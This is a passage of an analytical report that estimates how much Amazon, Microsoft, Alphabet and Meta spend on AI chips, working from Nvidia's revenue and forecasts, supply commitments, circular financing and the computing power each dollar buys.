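Google's sales of TPUs to other companies complicate the estimate further. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). In its release, Alphabet doesn't explain the increase but says that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to cloud revenue growth. Chips that Google buys for resale count as inventory rather than capex, so Broadcom's revenue increasingly overstates what Google spends on chips for its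 own data centers.

Estimates of computing power suggest a larger role for custom chips. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's providing much of the rest. Non-Nvidia chips might cost half as much for the same computing power, because a hyperscaler that designs its own chip avoids most of Nvidia's profit margin. At that assumed price, if hyperscalers bought nearly all the non-Nvidia chips but only about 60% of Nvidia's, they would spend about 55% as much on non-Nvidia chips as on Nvidia's.

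A range of 25% to 55% covers both methods. The lower end allows for the networking, CPUs and outside customers in the revenue figures.

### From Nvidia's revenue to chip spending

Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue of $60.1 billion for the October 2026 quarter equals 29% of the four companies' capex for July to September. Using AWS's capex in place of Amazon's raises the ratio to 33%. Estimating AI chip spending from this revenue takes four adjustments. The table shows the running total after each one, in billions of dollars.

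| Step | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Remove Oracle and other buyers (15% or 5%) | 51.1 | 57.1 |
| Adjust for timing | 45.7 | 54.6 |
| Remove networking (25% or 15%) | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| Add other suppliers' chips (25% or 55%) | 43 | 72 |

The share of Oracle and other buyers is an assumption, centered on the 10% used earlier. The networking range is centered on the 20% from the April quarter.

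The high case's only timing adjustment is to convert Nvidia's sales from fiscal to calendar quarters, again assuming even sales within each fiscal quarter. This lowers Hyperscale revenue by 4%, to about $57.5 billion. The low case also assumes that server makers take a month to turn Nvidia's parts into delivered racks, so it uses Nvidia's sales from June to August. These come to about $53.7 billion, 11% less than the reported figure.

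A comparison with capex should include the costs that server makers add, which are excluded from an estimate of chip spending. In the earlier made-up example, the server maker added 17% to the price of Nvidia's parts. Adding 17% to the timing-adjusted totals, which still include networking, gives $53–64 billion for finished Nvidia machines. That is 25–30% of the four companies' capex and 40–52% of their estimated spending on servers and networking.

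The remaining equipment spending, roughly $60–80 billion, has to cover custom and AMD chips, the servers built around them, ordinary servers, storage and other networking. The table allows $9–26 billion for the custom and AMD chips alone, so the two approaches are compatible, but they don't strongly confirm each other because the remainder covers so much else.

The estimate of other suppliers' chips is the least certain step. Raising it from 25% to 55%, with every other assumption at the high end, increases the result from $58 billion to $72 billion. The unadjusted Hyperscale figure of $60.1 billion is near the middle of the final range because the networking and other buyers it wrongly includes roughly offset the chips it omits. It could still be about 40% too high or 17% too low. These errors would offset each other less if hyperscalers moved more of their orders to custom chips.

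### Why the ratio moves

Hyperscale revenue has stayed between 28% and about 32% of the four companies' capex in the quarters for which both figures are available. Calculated from Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates, the ratio was 31% in the third quarter of 2025, about 32% in the first quarter of 2026 and 28% in the second. Changes of a few points are hard to interpret, partly because construction and chip purchases happen at different times.

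The owner of a $50 billion site might spend $15 billion on the building and power equipment over 18 months, then $35 billion on computers in the following six. Chips would go from none of the site's capex to nearly all of it. A company that keeps starting larger sites always has a lot of unfinished construction, which holds down the share of chips in its total capex. If it started no new sites, that share would rise for a while as it filled the existing ones with computers.

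Microsoft's recent spending fits this pattern. In October 2025, when half of its capex went on long-lived assets, Hood said that in recent years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for GPUs and CPUs rather than the chips themselves, as CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported. A year later, long-lived assets made up only a quarter of capex, though Microsoft's lease accounting explains part of the change.

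A shortage of electricity doesn't immediately affect the ratio, because chips waiting in storage already count in Nvidia's revenue and, once the hyperscaler has recorded the purchase, in its capex. Those chips can't be used until they are installed and powered. The ratio changes later if the hyperscaler delays further chip orders until it has somewhere to install them.

Nvidia's longer payment terms add another delay for companies that report cash capex, so a buyer may receive chips in one quarter and report the spending several quarters later.

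Delays at other companies can also affect a hyperscaler's capex. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because third-party capacity was arriving late, which suggests it counts some of that capacity as finance leases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN, an AI cloud company, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027. When such a company buys the chips, Nvidia may record the sale well before the capacity appears in Microsoft's capex.

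## What do Nvidia's forecasts imply for AI chip purchases in the next year?

Nvidia's forecasts imply total revenue of about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. Hyperscalers might account for $345–415 billion of that, up from about $220 billion in fiscal 2027. If the relationship between Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue and chip spending stays the same as in the October 2026 quarter, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would spend roughly $250–500 billion on AI chips from all suppliers.

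### The quarter to January 2027

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027. Analysts had expected $125.1 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Nvidia assumed no sales of data center compute products to China, according to the release reproduced by TechPowerUp. This assumption has little effect on the forecast, because shipments of Nvidia's older Hopper chips to China made up less than 1% of Data Center revenue in the July quarter.

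The January quarter forecast of $130 billion is 12% higher than the October quarter's $115.8 billion, but most of the increase comes from the January quarter having 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week was $8.91 billion in the October quarter (115.8 / 13) and would be $9.29 billion in the January quarter (130 / 14), which is only 4% more. A 13-week quarter at that rate would bring in $120.7 billion. The extra week also raises year-over-year growth from 77% to 91%.

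### The forecast for fiscal 2028

In August, Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028. *Nvidia postQ* (Kyal, 2026) reports that analysts had expected 44%. Nvidia raised its forecast to about 75% in November, and Kress repeated that figure on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

Nvidia's revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion. Adding the $130.0 billion forecast for the fourth quarter gives $423.7 billion for the year, and 75% growth would raise that to $741 billion.

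The forecast rose by more than the five-percentage-point increase in the growth rate alone would produce. Before the November results, analysts expected revenue of $109.1 billion for the October quarter and $125.1 billion for the next. With those figures, 70% growth would have produced about $700 billion. The new forecast is $41 billion higher, and about half of that difference comes from the larger fiscal 2027 base.

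Nvidia would have to grow much faster than its quarterly guidance implies. Starting from $120.7 billion for a 13-week quarter, revenue would have to rise about 18% every quarter, to roughly $142 billion, $168 billion, $198 billion and $233 billion. Either Nvidia was cautious in its January forecast or it expects supply to improve considerably during 2027.

Nvidia doesn't forecast Hyperscale revenue, so the table applies three possible shares to Data Center revenue of $689 billion. The $689 billion figure assumes Data Center stays at 93% of total revenue, as in the October quarter. The comparison figure of $220 billion for fiscal 2027 assumes a 56% hyperscale share in the January quarter.

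| Hyperscale share of Data Center revenue | Hyperscale revenue, fiscal 2028 | Growth from fiscal 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $345 billion | 57% |
| 56% | $386 billion | 76% |
| 60% | $414 billion | 88% |

The lowest share is based on Kress's remark that other customers will make up roughly half of the data center business. A higher share is also possible, because she expected hyperscale growth to pick up from the January quarter as Vera Rubin supply increased. A five-point error in the share changes the result by $34 billion, compared with $11 billion for a five-point error in Nvidia's growth forecast.

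Nvidia can also change the share by moving a company between categories. In the July quarter, it reclassified one company as Hyperscale after that company's business model changed, and revised earlier figures to match, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

### How accurate Nvidia's guidance has been

Nvidia usually beats its quarterly guidance. The table compares the midpoint of each forecast with reported revenue, in billions of dollars, for the eleven quarters from July 2023 to January 2026, and for October 2026.

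| Quarter ended | Midpoint of guidance | Result | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 23% |
| October 2023 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 13% |
| January 2024 | 20.0 | 22.1 | 11% |
| April 2024 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 9% |
| July 2024 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 7% |
| October 2024 | 32.5 | 35.1 | 8% |
| January 2025 | 37.5 | 39.3 | 5% |
| April 2025 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 2% |
| July 2025 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 4% |
| October 2025 | 54.0 | 57.0 | 6% |
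| January 2026 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 5% |
| October 2026 | 108.0 | 115.8 | 7% |

Each result was above the top of Nvidia's forecast range, which was 2% above the midpoint. The smallest excess came in the April 2025 quarter, when new US export rules stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. The early figures are probably of little use for judging the present, because AI demand had only just started to grow rapidly in 2023.

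Revenue exceeded Nvidia's forecasts by an average of about 5% in the last six quarters of the table. If it exceeds the January quarter's forecast by a similar amount, it will be about $136.5 billion, or 9% more per week than in the October quarter. Growth would still be slower than the October quarter's 20%. The growth needed in each quarter of fiscal 2028 would then fall from 18% to about 16%.

The same correction shouldn't be applied to the annual forecast, because quarterly guidance covers products that are mostly in production already, while the forecast for fiscal 2028 depends on factories, power supplies and financing up to fourteen months ahead.

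### Supply limits and customer orders

Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least through the end of fiscal 2028. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling next year", compared with Nvidia's own forecast of 70%. If she meant that revenue would double, customers would want about $847 billion of products in fiscal 2028 on the current base, $106 billion more than Nvidia now expects to sell.

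The true shortfall could be smaller, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, and a forecast doesn't oblige them to buy. Rental prices are better evidence that supply is tight. According to 财联社, Kress said in November that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

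When supply is short, Nvidia's revenue measures what it could deliver, and the hyperscalers' share depends partly on how Nvidia divides its chips among customers. Nvidia told investors that it prioritizes customers whose sites and funding are ready. A hyperscaler waiting for a building could therefore receive chips after an AI cloud company, even if the hyperscaler wanted more.

Nvidia has signed large contracts with suppliers to increase output. Its supply commitments, the amounts it has promised to pay for parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The July increase was mainly for memory, under long-term contracts with companies including Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026). In November, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for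 more substrates, the layered boards on which chips are mounted.

Of the $279 billion in commitments Nvidia had in July, $92 billion was due by the end of fiscal 2027 and $87 billion in fiscal 2028, a total of $179 billion. At Nvidia's reported and forecast profit margins, the products in its sales forecast would cost about $66 billion to make in the second half of fiscal 2027 and $204 billion in fiscal 2028. The $179 billion equals about two thirds of that $270 billion cost, and Nvidia later added another $111 billion in commitments. The comparison is rough because some payments are for products that Nvidia will sell later.

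These contracts show that Nvidia is confident, but they don't oblige its customers to buy chips. If demand fell, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That total is money Nvidia may have to pay out, not a backlog of orders.

Evidence of customers' commitments is less complete. By August, every major hyperscaler had ordered Vera Rubin, and AWS had announced plans to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Nvidia's July commentary lists supply commitments by year but gives no matching total for firm customer orders. A year earlier, Nvidia executives had cited "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on the company's most advanced chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued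 strong demand* (2025). Visibility can include purchases that customers have planned but not ordered.

### Circular financing

Nvidia also helps some of its customers pay for chips. For example, it might invest in an AI lab, which uses the money to rent computers from an AI cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips. Critics call this circular financing. They worry that some sales depend on Nvidia's own money, so a loss of confidence in AI companies could reduce its revenue and the value of its investments at the same time.

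The main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Amount | As of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investments already made in frontier AI labs | nearly $50 billion | August 2026 |
| Commitments to make further equity investments | $25 billion | July 2026 |
| Cloud computing that Nvidia will rent for its own research | $29 billion | July 2026 |
| Agreements to support AI cloud companies | $36 billion | July 2026 |
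| Guarantees, mainly for data center sites | $118 billion | October 2026 |

Nvidia may never have to pay some of these amounts, so they shouldn't all be added up as spending. It pays on a guarantee only if the customer defaults. Guarantees of up to $105 billion cover a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. They take effect in stages, with the first expected in fiscal 2029. In its agreements with AI cloud companies, Nvidia promises to pay for part of a site's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which helps the cloud company borrow. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the rental revenue above a set level.

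Kress responded to the criticism in August, arguing that the labs have proven demand but lack the credit history to finance data centers alone. She said Nvidia's investments were a small fraction of its expected free cash flow, and that its risk was limited because other customers could use the same equipment.

The last argument is convincing if one lab fails while others are short of computing power. It is much weaker if demand falls everywhere, because many owners would be looking for new tenants at once. GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* concluded that the strategy secures customers but increases Nvidia's exposure to their finances.

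Nvidia expects labs that it supports financially to contribute about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, or roughly $185 billion. Kress said the rest would come from companies with strong credit ratings or customers backed by such companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta don't need Nvidia's guarantees, so most of the direct support probably affects sales to AI cloud companies and labs building their own sites.

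Hyperscalers are still indirectly exposed to the labs, because the labs rent from them too. If half of the $185 billion went through hyperscalers, that half ($92.5 billion) would be 24% of the $386 billion in the middle case above. Nvidia hasn't published the actual proportion.

The computing that Nvidia rents back is a much smaller issue. Nvidia has agreed to pay about $8 billion for it in fiscal 2028. Even if all of that went to hyperscalers, it would equal only 2% of their purchases in the middle case. Nvidia's longer payment terms may also help some hyperscalers, but they still have to pay for the chips.

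### From dollars to computing power

Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity has risen from about $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, according to Kress. These figures are lower than Huang's 2025 estimates.

We can estimate Nvidia's revenue per rack from the Ohio project. Nvidia expects 4.25 gigawatts there to support about 1.5 million GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. A rack of 72 GPUs would therefore use about 204 kilowatts. At $40 billion of Nvidia revenue per gigawatt, that comes to $8.2 million per rack, including networking equipment outside the rack. Nvidia may fill the site with a later generation, so this is only a rough guide to revenue per Vera Rubin rack.

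A Blackwell rack, assumed earlier to draw 130 kilowatts, needs about 163 kilowatts of site power if a fifth of that power goes to cooling and losses. At $25 billion in revenue per gigawatt, Nvidia would receive $4.1 million per rack.

The next table shows what $10 billion would buy. Speeds are the theoretical maximums for four-bit arithmetic in Nvidia's published specifications. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Inference means running a trained model.

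| | Blackwell Ultra | Vera Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia revenue per rack | $4.1 million | $8.2 million |
| Racks | about 2,460 | about 1,225 |
| Power for the site | 400 megawatts | 250 megawatts |
| Peak inference speed per rack | 1.1 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| Total peak inference speed | 2,700 exaflops | 4,400 exaflops |

By this estimate, a dollar spent on Vera Rubin buys 63% more peak inference speed than one spent on Blackwell Ultra. Peak training speed is about 2.5 exaflops per Vera Rubin rack, so the training gain is only 13%. With Huang's older figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, the inference gain would be close to 100%.

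Nvidia claims a much larger gain, 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra, but peak speed per megawatt in the table rises only 2.6 times. Nvidia's figure probably comes from a task limited mainly by memory or communication between chips, so it shouldn't be applied to all the computing that hyperscalers buy.

In the middle case for fiscal 2028, the conversion gives very different growth rates for spending, inference speed and power. Suppose hyperscalers bought only Blackwell in fiscal 2027 and buy only Vera Rubin in fiscal 2028. Their spending would rise 76% and the combined peak inference speed of the chips they bought would nearly triple, but the power needed would rise only about 10%, from 8.8 to 9.7 gigawatts. The actual shift is more gradual, since Vera Rubin already brought in nearly $20 billion in the October quarter.

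By the same estimate, the two million GPUs in the AWS plan would cost roughly $113 billion at the Blackwell price and $227 billion at the Vera Rubin price, or $14–28 billion a quarter over two years. AWS's total capex was $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the plan would be a large part of its spending even if AWS bought mostly cheaper systems.

### Memory prices and profit margins

Each dollar will buy less computing power because memory has become more expensive. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to 71–72% in the January quarter, then settle at 72–73% in fiscal 2028. Kress blamed memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected, and said price increases for customers would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028.

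The fall in margin means the cost of making $100 worth of products rises from $25.20 to about $28.50, or 13%. If Nvidia's selling prices and product mix stay the same in the January quarter, it absorbs that increase, and its revenue for the same equipment is no higher. The lower margin alone therefore doesn't distort the January forecast as a measure of purchases.

In fiscal 2028, customers start to pay part of the extra cost. If production costs rose another 10%, the same products would cost Nvidia $31.35 to make, and it would have to charge about $114 to earn a 72.5% margin. At that price, 75% revenue growth would mean only about 54% more equipment. If the $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin doesn't yet include the price increase, Vera Rubin's advantage over Blackwell in inference speed per dollar would shrink from 63% to 43%, and its advantage in training would disappear.
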